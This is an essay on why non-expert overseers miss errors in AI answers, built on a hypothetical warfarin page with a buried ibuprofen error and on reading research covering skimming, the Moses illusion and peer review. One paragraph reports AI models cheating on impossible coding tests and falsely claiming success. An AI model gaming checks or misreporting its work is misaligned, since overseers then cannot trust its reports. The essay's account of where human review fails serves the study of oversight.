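# What research on reading and expertise says about supervising AI answers outside one's own field

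## What a non-expert overseer has to do

An overseer decides whether an AI system's answer is good enough to use, and accepts, rejects or grades it. Many overseers are non-experts on the subject, who could not have produced the answer and lack the training to check it from memory. Cognitive psychologists have long studied how people read, which errors they miss and how well they judge their own understanding, and their findings suggest where a non-expert is likely to go wrong.

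In a hypothetical case, an AI system writes a 2,000-word web page for a patient charity, aimed at people who take warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The charity's editor, who has no medical training, has to approve the text or send it back. Nearly all of it is sound, but about two-thirds of the way down, a short list of steps for an aching joint includes taking ibuprofen with food. A pharmacist would stop there, because taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. The editor keeps ibuprofen at home and has never thought of it as dangerous.

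### What overseers face in late 2026

The editor's job is easy by current standards. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of one of its 2026 models, that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and has helped solve long-open problems. OpenAI also lists more routine uses, such as online research, summaries, scientific data analysis and software testing. Few people who receive a proof from such a system could have written it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) discusses future problems that will be too technical, or span too many disciplines, for any one person to verify in full.

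Overseers can't assume that the system knows better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Overseers also can't rely on a system's own report that the work is finished. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests on impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both.

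The overseer also has a lot to read. Some of the clearest figures come from software, because programmers already review one another's changes before they go into a product. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites data from Meta showing that, over a year, the typical change grew by 106% in lines of code and the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%. If both averages describe the same changes, colleagues have about three times as much code to read for each developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling.

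Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Developers described fatigue, shallow review and skipped review. Of those who answered the question, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Those who used AI to help with reviewing reported no less difficulty keeping up. These findings are self-reported by professionals reading in their own field, an advantage the charity's editor doesn't have.

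An overseer's verdict decides what people use. The warfarin page, for example, goes online if the editor approves it. The verdict can also help train later models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a "reward model" that predicts those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is fitted to people's preferences, it can give a wrong answer a high score if overseers like that answer.

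RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes another part, in which the reward comes from results that can be verified, as in much of mathematics and code. Human judgement matters most where results cannot be verified, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that it is least reliable there. They use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They say that human approval does not indicate that an answer to such a task is correct.

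### Four steps to catching the error

To catch the ibuprofen line, the editor must read the passage, notice a conflict, have or find the knowledge that settles it, and act on the doubt.

A non-expert overseer has to read the whole answer, which is the requirement that a large volume of text most directly threatens. An overseer who checks only the opening, the headings and the last paragraph will miss an error anywhere else.

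Noticing is harder to define, because the ibuprofen line has to conflict with something, either another sentence in the answer or something the editor already knows. If the answer warns near the top that bleeding is the main danger of warfarin but never mentions that ibuprofen affects bleeding, the editor has to supply that fact to see the conflict. A pharmacist would notice the problem and know the answer at practically the same moment, but the editor has to feel some vague unease, such as wondering whether just any painkiller is fine with warfarin, before knowing the answer.

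*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) says that non-specialists cannot reliably tell whether health advice is clinically appropriate, because they lack the structured knowledge needed to judge it. That seems right for the answer as a whole but too strong for the ibuprofen line, where anyone can settle the doubt by looking up the two drug names together. That search is quick once the editor has noticed something, but a 2,000-word answer may contain a hundred claims, and an editor who doesn't know which one to look up would have to search for much longer.

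The evidence suggests that acting on doubt is harder than it sounds. In the experiment behind *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people read warnings about the risks of using language models for health information. They trusted the models less afterward, but were no more confident about deciding when to rely on them. They intended to be careful but had no clear idea of what to do differently.

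People sometimes abandon a correct answer when an AI gives them a wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer and its sources. In 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer. Overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the system's help, which is part of why it is hard to argue people out of deference (adopting an answer because the AI gave it).

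Some invented numbers show how the steps compound. Say the editor has a 0.6 chance of reading the line with any attention. Having read it, the editor has a 0.5 chance of noticing that something might be off, and having noticed, a 0.5 chance of knowing or finding the fact that settles the matter. Then

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

so the editor reaches a well-founded objection about one time in seven. Acting on it can only bring the figure down. If the editor speaks up four times in five, the chance of a catch is 0.12.

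None of these values comes from data, but multiplying them shows the most that any single improvement can do. An editor who reads every word raises the chance of reading the relevant line from 0.6 to 1, but the chance of reaching a sound objection is still only 0.25. Perfect skill at looking things up, with the other two chances unchanged, raises it to 0.30. If a colleague points at the ibuprofen line and asks whether it's safe, the overseer no longer has to find the line or notice the problem alone, so the chance rises to 0.5, which is the chance of settling the question.

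Such a colleague is plausible. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026), which concerns an online health community, treats who notices a bad AI output and acts on it as a social question. The rest of the arithmetic here assumes one person working alone, as in most of the experiments.

### Keeping score

An editor who rejected every answer would never publish a wrong one, but would be no use to the charity. A fair score therefore needs at least two counts: false acceptances, where the editor approves a wrong answer (many papers call these false positives), and false rejections, where the editor rejects a right one.

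Two further measures concern the overseer's confidence. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgments that are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct judgments from incorrect ones. The table shows six judgments by an imaginary overseer.

| AI answer | In truth | Verdict | Confidence in verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | accept | 90% | correct |
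| B | right | accept | 80% | correct |
| C | right | accept | 70% | correct |
| D | right | reject | 70% | false rejection |
| E | wrong | reject | 80% | correct |
| F | wrong | accept | 90% | false acceptance |

This overseer falsely rejects one of four right answers and falsely accepts one of two wrong ones, so four of the six verdicts are correct, or 67%. Someone who accepted all six answers without reading them would also score 67%. The problem gets worse as the AI system improves, because accepting every answer from a system that is right 95% of the time is 95% accurate. Overall accuracy therefore reveals little about whether an overseer catches errors. The share of wrong answers that the overseer accepts measures this directly.

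The overseer in the table is poorly calibrated, with confidence averaging 80% when only 67% of the verdicts are correct. That is overconfidence of 13 points. Discrimination is even worse, because confidence averages 80% on both correct and mistaken verdicts and so doesn't help tell them apart. The overseer could fix the average calibration by saying "67%" every time, but the charity still wouldn't know which verdicts to recheck.

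People make both kinds of error in practice. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to rate 15 short chatbot replies about common complaints. The researchers labeled ten replies accurate and five inaccurate, and no clinician checked the labels. For the inaccurate replies, participants agreed that the reply was accurate in 130 of 575 judgments, a false acceptance rate of 23%. For the accurate replies, they disagreed that the reply was accurate in 156 of 1,150 judgments, or 14%. Many of the other judgments were neutral, but someone deciding whether to publish a reply can't stay neutral.

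Acceptance varied widely around the average. Only 11% accepted the bad advice on heartburn, while 36% accepted it on a headache with disturbed vision. These were brief replies about familiar complaints, so they don't settle much about a 2,000-word answer with a single bad line, where readers seem likely to catch the error less often.

Confidence can fail to discriminate between right and wrong judgments. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 98 people guess whether a doctor or an AI system had written a short medical answer. The participants were right about half the time. On the doctors' answers, their confidence averaged 3.94 out of 5 whether the guess was right or wrong. Misjudging authorship is less likely to cause harm than misjudging a drug interaction, but uninformative confidence is a problem in either case.

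### How researchers study the problem

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a problem close to the editor's, in which people with no clinical training, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature, would have to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice.

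Studying this kind of oversight requires someone who knows the correct answers. Bowman and colleagues use a design called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed. The AI system is more capable at the task than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. The non-experts work with the system without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end. In simpler versions, an existing answer key replaces the experts.

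Several oversight experiments take their questions from QuALITY, a reading test that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built from long passages, mostly science fiction stories and magazine articles. The passages average 5,159 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), and the test has 6,737 questions with four options each. Most readers who had 45 seconds per question got about half of the questions wrong, while the majority vote of three readers with unlimited time was right 93.5% of the time.

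An experimenter can turn ordinary readers into "non-experts" by withholding the text or limiting their time to read it. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes for stories that would normally take 15 to 30. Without AI help, four of their five participants averaged 49%. The fifth scored 89%, and the researchers excluded that person from the results because the design requires participants who do worse than the model.

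QuALITY models the reading step well but the knowledge step poorly, because the passage contains everything a reader needs and more time is enough to find it. The editor could not learn what ibuprofen does by spending more time with the warfarin page.

Most of the psychology research on skimming, missed errors and misplaced confidence used textbook passages, news stories and everyday devices, so applying it to AI answers is an inference that needs testing. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found little empirical work on cognitive biases in scalable oversight settings.

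The inference could be wrong in either direction. An editor can question an AI system about its answer, which isn't possible with a textbook, and that might make errors easier to catch than the older studies predict. But Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, so a reviewer whose habits formed on human writing may look in the wrong places. They suggest running tests on tasks that a specialist can judge easily and a non-expert cannot, which here would mean having the pharmacist and the editor review the same page.

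## What readers take in when they skim

The editor can't catch the ibuprofen line without reading it, and the chance of reading it depends on how much time the editor spends on the page. Psychologists have measured how fast people read and what they lose when they read faster.

### How long a full reading takes

In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert used 190 studies to estimate that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute on average, with most between 175 and 300. At that average speed, a reader takes nearly eight and a half minutes to finish the 2,000-word warfarin page and reaches the ibuprofen line after about five and a half. An editor with only three minutes, reading at the same speed, will stop at around word 700.

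Much of the limit comes from the eyes. People take in text during fixations, the brief pauses between one eye movement and the next. Brysbaert quotes a rough calculation by the psychologist Mark Seidenberg, in which a reader makes four fixations a second and sees about seven letters clearly in each:

4 × 60 × 7 = 1,680 letters a minute

Dividing by six, for a five-letter word and a space, gives 280 words a minute.

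Some oversight experiments demand far more than this. A language model's tokens are often parts of words, so a passage of 5,000 tokens has about 3,750 words and takes about 16 minutes to read at the average speed. (QuALITY counts tokens differently, so 5,000 of its tokens would take longer.) Wen and colleagues, who studied what happens when AI systems train on human approval, gave evaluators three minutes. Reading 3,750 words in that time means

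3,750 ÷ 3 = 1,250 words a minute

or about five words at every fixation, when only seven or eight letters are clear. Even the five minutes that Bowman and colleagues allowed would require 750 words a minute for a passage of this length.

Brysbaert cites a 2016 review of speed reading by Keith Rayner and colleagues, which explains why nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. Understanding begins to fall well below that speed. In a 1982 experiment Brysbaert describes, Ronald Carver presented 100-word passages at about 80 to 500 words a minute. People understood less of each passage as the speed rose, and the amount they took in per minute peaked at a speed of 300 words a minute. Skimming still gives readers a moderate grasp of a text, enough to decide whether an article is worth reading.

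Searching for mistakes can take longer than ordinary reading. Several old speed tests asked students to mark a word that spoiled the sense of a short paragraph, such as "flower-store" in a story about buying shoes. Undergraduates read easy paragraphs at 309 words a minute, while the averages on two tests with college-level text ranged from 130 to 212. Those two tests also ran for longer, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. At the college-level speeds, the warfarin page would take between nine and fifteen minutes, and its ibuprofen line is harder to spot than the out-of-place words in those tests.

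AI-generated prose probably doesn't change these calculations much. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on eye-tracking records and used it to predict reading times for 496 news articles and AI rewrites of them. The rewrites used longer and rarer words, and their predicted reading time per word was 1.6% higher. They were also slightly shorter, so their predicted total reading time was 1.2% lower. The difference per word was only 3.5 milliseconds, while the model's average error on test texts was about 15 milliseconds, so the safest conclusion is that the two kinds of text take about equally long to read.

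### What skimmers keep and lose

Skimmers read some parts of a text and skip others. If they could tell which parts mattered, they would lose little by it.

In 1982, Michael Masson tested whether skimmers pick out the important ideas in a text (summarized in Duggan and Payne, 2009, *Text skimming*). People read texts of 400 to 1,000 words at different speeds, then judged whether statements agreed with what they had read. The statements covered important ideas, minor details, and inferences from the text. Faster reading reduced accuracy by roughly the same amount on all three. If skimmers had been choosing well, their accuracy should have fallen less on important ideas than on details. Later studies with shorter passages also found little sign of effective selection.

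Duggan and Payne suspected that such short texts gave skimmers too little to choose from. They gave 32 students two magazine articles of just over 3,000 words, with about five minutes for each, not enough to read even half at normal speed. The students could skim one article however they liked. They saw only the first or second half of the other and read it straight through. They then judged whether 54 statements about the whole of each article were true. The researchers had altered half of the statements to contradict the article. The table shows how often students called a statement true.

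| Statements about | True ones, after skimming | True ones, after half the text | False ones, after skimming | False ones, after half the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| important ideas | 83% | 67% | 28% | 29% |
| minor details | 70% | 61% | 40% | 32% |
| inferences | 77% | 68% | 31% | 27% |

Skimming helped with the important ideas. On details and inferences, skimmers were not reliably better at telling true statements from false ones than people who had never seen half the article. They recognized more of the true details but also accepted more of the false ones.

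That pattern comes from a general tendency to answer "true", which is worrying in someone whose job is to reject wrong answers. Duggan and Payne suggest that skimmers form an incomplete situation model (their mental picture of what the text describes), and that their impression of what they have understood may not match it. However, the tendency to answer "true" reappeared in only one of the three later experiments. The students were also answering from memory, whereas an editor can look back at the page if something prompts them to.

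Duggan and Payne explain skimming as a form of satisficing, or settling for what is good enough. A skimmer starts a paragraph and roughly tracks how much useful information it provides. When that amount drops below some threshold, the skimmer jumps to the start of the next paragraph. Someone with very little time sets a high threshold and leaves each paragraph sooner.

In their second experiment, Duggan and Payne tracked students' eyes as they skimmed. Skimmers spent more time per word on the first half of a paragraph than on the second. They also favored paragraphs near the top of a page and pages near the start of the article. They often glanced across a whole page before starting to read. Nearly all of them took the pages in order, so they mostly read forwards and skipped parts, with little jumping around.

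It is less clear how much skill this involves. The comparison group in the second experiment saw only the first half of every paragraph, or only the second half, and did about as well as the skimmers. Skimmers in the first experiment may therefore have gained mainly by spreading their time across the whole article. Duggan and Payne (2011), in *Skim reading by satisficing*, re-examined the same eye movements and concluded that skimmers did direct their attention to the most important information, and remembered more as a result. On web pages, however, *The impact of hyperlinks skim reading and perceived importance* (2022) found that a sentence's importance had less influence on how people read it when they were skimming than when they were reading for comprehension, although cues such as links and sentence length were easy to see. Skimmers can probably pick out important information, but only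 roughly, and partly by a sentence's position.

### Where an error is most likely to escape

Satisficing makes sense for readers who want the gist, because writers tend to put important material first. But an overseer who reads this way can miss a harmful mistake in a sentence that adds little to the gist.

Skimmers can easily miss qualifications. A paragraph on painkillers might open with general advice and end with a list of patients who should ignore it, so an editor who stops halfway never checks the list. Skimmers can also miss the later steps of a long procedure or argument, because they spend less time on whatever comes late. The ibuprofen line has both problems, since it is one item in a list and comes two-thirds of the way down.

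Non-experts, at least, are also likely to abandon dense paragraphs early, because a paragraph full of unfamiliar terms gives them little information for the time they spend on it. Duggan and Payne describe a 2007 experiment by Reader and Payne that offers some support. People had 15 minutes to study four texts of varying difficulty about the human heart, and those who already knew more about the heart spent more of their time on the harder texts. If the same holds within a single answer, the pharmacist would keep reading the paragraph on how the liver breaks down warfarin, while the editor would move on.

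These conclusions are inferred from how people read text without errors. In Duggan and Payne's experiments, the false statements appeared only in the test afterwards, so readers had no mistakes to catch while skimming. A direct test would place the same error early, late, in a qualification and in a dense paragraph of a long AI answer, and count how often overseers caught it in each position. Researchers who have tracked how people read AI answers have so far measured attention, but not whether readers catch errors.

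### How people read AI answers

The largest of these studies fits the prediction fairly well. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) had 59 online workers question AI systems about topics chosen to be familiar by name but not well known, and used webcams to estimate where the workers were looking. On average, the workers gave more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They reached the end of short answers quickly and went back over what they had read, but they moved more slowly through longer answers and spent more of their time on the early part.

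Averages hide differences between readers. Some read steadily to the end, some read to a certain point and then turned back, and some barely read the answer at all. The true share who barely read may be higher than these data suggest, because the researchers screened out workers who looked at little of the text and dropped 24 of the original 83 after checking their summaries. When two answers appeared side by side, people focused on the opening words of the right-hand answer, but slightly further down in the left-hand one.

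Chang and colleagues also found that the further someone had read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it. The researchers think this is because people tend to finish answers they like. In a smaller eye-tracking study of 24 people, *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) found different reading patterns for preferred and non-preferred answers. If liking comes first, people reject an answer that makes a poor impression after reading only part of it, and they miss its later errors. That does no harm when they only need to choose the better of two answers, but it is a poor way to find out what is wrong with either.

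When a report has headings, readers often skip sections or read them out of order. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyzes how people use a tool that writes research reports in expandable sections, each with a short summary. Users skipped the introduction 43% of the time, and in 52% of reports they opened at least some sections out of sequence. This probably helps people who want one particular fact, but an overseer who leaves a section closed hasn't checked it, wherever it comes in the report.

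The benefit of skimming also depends on how easily readers can move between pages. When Duggan and Payne arranged their articles like a website and made students go up and down a menu to change pages, skimming no longer gave any advantage on important ideas. The advantage came back when they linked related pages directly. An interface that hides an answer behind several clicks could therefore make a hurried overseer miss some of the gist as well as the details.

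### Length and missed errors

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured whether people caught wrong AI answers of different lengths. The researchers showed 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions, such as whether a statement about free speech depended on a particular assumption. Each question came with an AI system's reasoning and a yes-or-no conclusion, and the participants had to say whether the AI's response was correct. Eight responses were correct, and in the other seven the researchers had left the reasoning intact and put an error in the conclusion. The table gives the estimates from their statistical model.

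| Length of AI response | Wrong responses caught | 95% interval | Right responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 25% | 13–42% | 72% |
| medium | 54% | 36–71% | 81% |
| long | 31% | 17–49% | 80% |

Participants mostly accepted the AI's answers, and they caught fewer than half of the wrong short and long responses, which is worse than guessing at random.

The evidence for the apparent advantage of medium length is much weaker. The intervals are wide, and the researchers sorted the 15 responses into three groups by word count instead of writing short, medium and long versions of the same response. That leaves only two or three wrong responses per group on average. If the errors in the medium group happened to be easier to spot, the result would look the same. The researchers' model allows for differences in question difficulty, but it has very few questions from which to estimate them.

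"Long" also means something different here than it does for the warfarin page. The responses ran from 42 to 150 words, and the longest takes less than 40 seconds to read at normal speed, so a shortage of reading time can't explain any effect of length. Longer explanations might make people more confident, for instance. The errors were also in the conclusion, where even a hurried reader is likely to look.

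Participants didn't need outside knowledge to spot the wrong conclusions, which conflicted with the reasoning just above them. Some noticed, and one wrote that the breakdown seemed fine "but then there is a switch at the end". Friedman and colleagues report that participants often trusted the step-by-step reasoning even when the conclusion was wrong, and tended to defer to the conclusion instead of examining how the AI had reached it.

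## Why readers miss errors in text they can follow

An editor may read a whole page about warfarin and still not check the line about ibuprofen, because people can understand a sentence without comparing it with anything that would show it to be false.

### How readers build meaning from a text

Graesser and Zwaan summarize psychologist Walter Kintsch's widely used theory of comprehension, which has three levels. The "surface code" is the exact wording, which people usually retain only for the clause they are reading. The "textbase" is the meaning of what the text states, without its wording. The "situation model", or mental picture, also draws on what the reader already knows.

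Suppose the warfarin page contains this passage:

> Warfarin slows blood clotting. This makes bleeding more likely. If a joint aches, rest it and take ibuprofen with food.

The editor turns the words into propositions, small units of meaning such as "warfarin slows clotting". Working memory holds only a few of these at once. Kintsch and van Dijk (1978) proposed in *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* that readers therefore work in cycles, each time linking the latest propositions to ones still in mind. "This" in the second sentence refers to the slowed clotting, so the editor can easily link that sentence to the first. The third sentence changes the subject, but the editor knows the page is for people on warfarin and links the advice to them.

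*Comprehension through explanation* describes how the propositions also bring related knowledge to mind. For the editor, "ibuprofen" brings to mind headaches and a box in the kitchen cupboard, and "with food" brings to mind the usual advice about protecting the stomach. These ideas fit together, so the editor pictures someone with a sore knee taking a tablet after lunch. The pharmacist forms the same textbase but also knows that ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, and so pictures a bleeding patient whose blood can't clot properly.

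Readers rely heavily on this picture. Richter and Singer (2017) cite a story in which a bear is older than a hawk and the hawk is older than a wolf. After reading it, people are faster and more accurate at confirming that the bear is older than the wolf, which the story never stated, than at confirming the sentences it contained.

Readers find a text coherent when its statements connect with one another and with what they already know. A false statement can connect in both ways. The editor could summarize the passage accurately and answer questions about it without checking any of it.

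### The Moses illusion

People also miss errors that they have the knowledge to catch. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although the Ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes the original experiments, which Erickson and Mattson published in 1981. Although participants had the relevant knowledge and knew that some questions might be distorted, they answered 52.3% of the distorted ones as if nothing were wrong. The rate fell to 26.5% when the wrong name came at the start of a statement and participants had to judge the statement true or false.

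People seem to miss slips in a question, rather than notice them and politely answer what they think the experimenter meant. Reder and Kusbit told some participants to answer literally and others to overlook small slips. If people were noticing slips and then ignoring them, overlooking them should have been harder than answering literally, but participants found it easier.

Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted. Every question included the option "can't say", which was the right response to the distorted ones. The students answered 49% of the distorted questions as if they were undistorted. Some of those answers may reflect ignorance, since a separate group could supply the correct names and terms only about 70% of the time, but the Moses illusion persisted in later experiments. Paying people for correct answers reduced it only slightly.

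The leading explanation is partial matching, in which people compare a sentence with what they remember only until enough of it fits. Asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many people answer "two" even though they know the story is about Noah. Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure, and everything else in the question belongs to the right story. The illusion vanished when Erickson and Mattson used Nixon's name instead.

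The errors readers miss are therefore the ones that resemble the correct answer. Any editor would stop at a line telling patients to drink bleach for an aching joint, but could miss one that wrongly tells patients on warfarin to take ibuprofen. Ibuprofen is an ordinary painkiller, and it appears where a correct page would probably name acetaminophen (paracetamol), the usual suggestion for these patients.

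### Contradictions in plain view

An overseer may not notice a contradiction even when both conflicting statements are on the page. Markman (1979) explains in *Realizing that you don't understand* that a reader has to store both statements, draw any inferences needed to see that they conflict, bring both to mind together and compare them. Children in the third to sixth grades could do all this, but didn't do it unprompted.

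Adults can miss contradictions even when told to look for them. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) gave 94 psychology students short expository texts and told them to search for contradictions. The contradictory sentences were next to each other at the end of the text, and students could reread as much as they liked. One passage described unpredictable swings in public opinion, then explained "this stability" in voters' opinions. Students also rated their understanding of each text on a four-point scale, and the researchers counted 3 or 4 as high.

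| Length of text | How the contradictory information appeared | Missed the contradiction | Missed it and rated their understanding high |
|---|---|---|---|
| one paragraph | as already established | 5 of 47 | 3 of 47 |
| one paragraph | as new | 15 of 47 | 7 of 47 |
| three paragraphs | as already established | 17 of 47 | 11 of 47 |
| three paragraphs | as new | 29 of 47 | 24 of 47 |

The phrase "this stability" refers to something the reader should already have met, but a reader who looks back for it finds the swings instead. In the other version, the sentence ended "thus stabilizing political opinions", which sounds like a new conclusion. Glenberg and colleagues argue that readers add new information to what they have without trying to match it to anything. Practical instructions usually read as new information, so "take ibuprofen with food" gives the editor no reason to look back.

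Searching for contradictions also produced false alarms. Students reported contradictions in 17% of the consistent one-paragraph texts and 30% of the consistent three-paragraph texts, although the longer texts had more sentences that students could flag by mistake.

Two earlier, unpublished experiments by the same researchers come closer to the editor's task. Students read a 1,600-word text on visual perception in which a late passage contradicted an unstated implication of the earlier text. In the second experiment, 95% were confident they had understood that passage, and none said in interviews that they had noticed the contradiction. The researchers hadn't asked the students to look for one, so these results probably overstate what a vigilant editor would miss. But the editor has to make a harder inference, one that requires a fact that isn't on the page.

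Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they understand a text until they hit a problem, such as an unfamiliar technical term. This assumption saves effort and is usually reasonable in familiar subjects. Every word in the ibuprofen line is familiar, so nothing prompts readers to question the assumption.

### Evidence that readers do check

Other psychologists, including Tobias Richter, Murray Singer, Edward O'Brien and Anne Cook, argue that readers constantly check what they read without trying to, a process they call validation. *Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026) describes O'Brien and Cook's version, in which each sentence activates related information from earlier in the text or from long-term memory. The reader links the two, then checks whether they match. This process is automatic and can continue after the reader has moved on to the next sentence.

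Reading times support this view. In one story, two friends see men playing cards in a park, and several sentences later one friend wants to go back to the chess game. People read the chess sentence and the one after it more slowly than they do in a version where the men were playing chess from the start.

Readers also seem unable to stop checking whether what they read is true. *More than true or false* describes a task by Richter and colleagues in which people read statements one word at a time and judged only whether the last word was spelled correctly. They took longer to confirm a correct spelling when the statement was false, even though its truth was irrelevant to the task.

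Singer and colleagues (2023) found a way to reconcile these results with the missed contradictions by using the same stories in two tasks. People reading normally slowed down at the inconsistent sentences. But when the researchers asked people to judge whether each sentence was consistent with what came before, they judged nearly half of the inconsistent ones to be consistent. A conflict can therefore slow reading without the reader noticing it.

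Frick and Schüler repeated the judgment task with 180 people and 20 stories. Participants missed 43% of the inconsistent target sentences and wrongly flagged about 4% of the consistent ones. Illustrating the earlier detail with a picture made no difference.

Forgetting doesn't fully explain the misses. When the text had no pictures, participants caught 56% of the contradictions. In a later memory test, however, they chose the earlier detail, alone or together with the conflicting one, about 78% of the time. So in at least a fifth of cases, people missed the contradiction but later chose the detail that would have revealed it, although some may have been guessing.

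Richter and Maier divide validation into two steps. Readers first check the text automatically. If they detect a conflict, they may then deliberately try to resolve it, depending partly on their goals. An overseer can decide to be thorough in the second step, but that helps little if they detect no conflict in the first.

The first step can only use knowledge that the reader has and recalls at the time. *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* defines plausibility as how well a scenario fits prior knowledge. The false statements in Richter's spelling task contradicted easily accessible world knowledge, and the chess story itself supplied both conflicting pieces of information. The editor doesn't know how ibuprofen affects bleeding, and taking it for a sore joint fits very well with what the editor does know, so the automatic check would probably work as it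 should and find nothing wrong.

If so, the pharmacist would probably slow down at the ibuprofen line, while the editor would read it at normal speed. This prediction goes beyond the experiments above, which mostly used facts that readers knew or had just read.

### What qualified reviewers miss

Experts can also miss errors. Medical journals have tested peer reviewers, the researchers who assess papers before publication, by planting errors for them to find. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers with nine major methodological errors in each. On average, reviewers found 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. An earlier trial at the same journal, with 420 reviewers and eight planted weaknesses, had a similar result.

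Reviewers can correctly reject a paper after missing most of its errors, because one serious flaw is enough. Biased randomization, in which the method of assigning patients to treatments favors one group, was the flaw they caught most often. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest. The editor also needs only one good reason to send the warfarin page back. But if the editor finds only a different mistake, the charity may fix that one and still publish the ibuprofen line.

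Training helped peer reviewers find slightly more errors for a while. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) compared reviewers who used a self-taught package or attended a workshop with others who had no training. On the next paper, the trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, against 2.13 for the untrained group. Six months later the advantage was no longer apparent. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, at 92% and 84% against 76%. Because every paper had planted errors, the trial can't show whether trained reviewers had become more discerning or just harsher.

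Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* combines ten trials and concludes that training may make little or no difference to the quality of reviews. Its estimate for finding errors comes from a single study, in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors on average and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Most of the training courses were short, and longer ones might help more.

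Judging a trial's methods takes expertise, but medical readers also miss contradictions that take very little expertise to spot. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a published heart trial. The report contained 39 pairs of statements or results that could not both be true. For example, one group had 200 patients, so its percentages should have been multiples of 0.5, yet a table gave 18.1%. Another measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, a drop of 7, but the change was reported as −29.3.

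These readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies. 62% of the readers found none, and 82% missed even the most frequently noticed one. Those who reported their time spent a median of 20 minutes. Spending longer and having published more papers both helped slightly.

Tables full of numbers are harder to check than a page of advice, and half of the readers were medical students, so the 95% figure doesn't apply directly to the editor. The readers' accounts may be more relevant, because they show how easily people asked to check a document can start reading it for its content. Although they had been told to look for discrepancies, many said they had been looking for conclusions in the results or comparing the two groups of patients. Only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the main tables.

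Careful readers also catch different errors. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists independently searched 100 trial reports. Of the 479 discrepancies the team eventually agreed on, 62% were spotted by only one scientist and 14% by all three.

### Three kinds of error

The errors in these studies take different kinds of knowledge to find. Earlier research on children, such as *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?*, also distinguished contradictions within a text from conflicts with a known fact. For an overseer, it helps to divide known facts further into those most people know and those only specialists know.

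| Kind of error | Hypothetical example on the warfarin page | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| contradiction within the text | one section says to take the tablet in the evening, another says the morning | both statements in mind at once |
| conflict with common knowledge | a hard blow to the head needs no medical attention | an everyday fact that comes to mind at the right moment |
| conflict with specialist knowledge | take ibuprofen with food for an aching joint | a fact the editor has never learned |

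With more time and care, the editor has a fair chance of finding either of the first two kinds of error. Care alone helps far less with the ibuprofen line, because nothing on the page marks it as the claim to look up.

In the invented figures from the opening case, the editor had a 0.5 chance of noticing that something might be off. For an error like this one, that now looks generous. If the chance is 0.1 and the other values stay the same, then

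0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03

so the editor reaches a sound objection about one time in 33.

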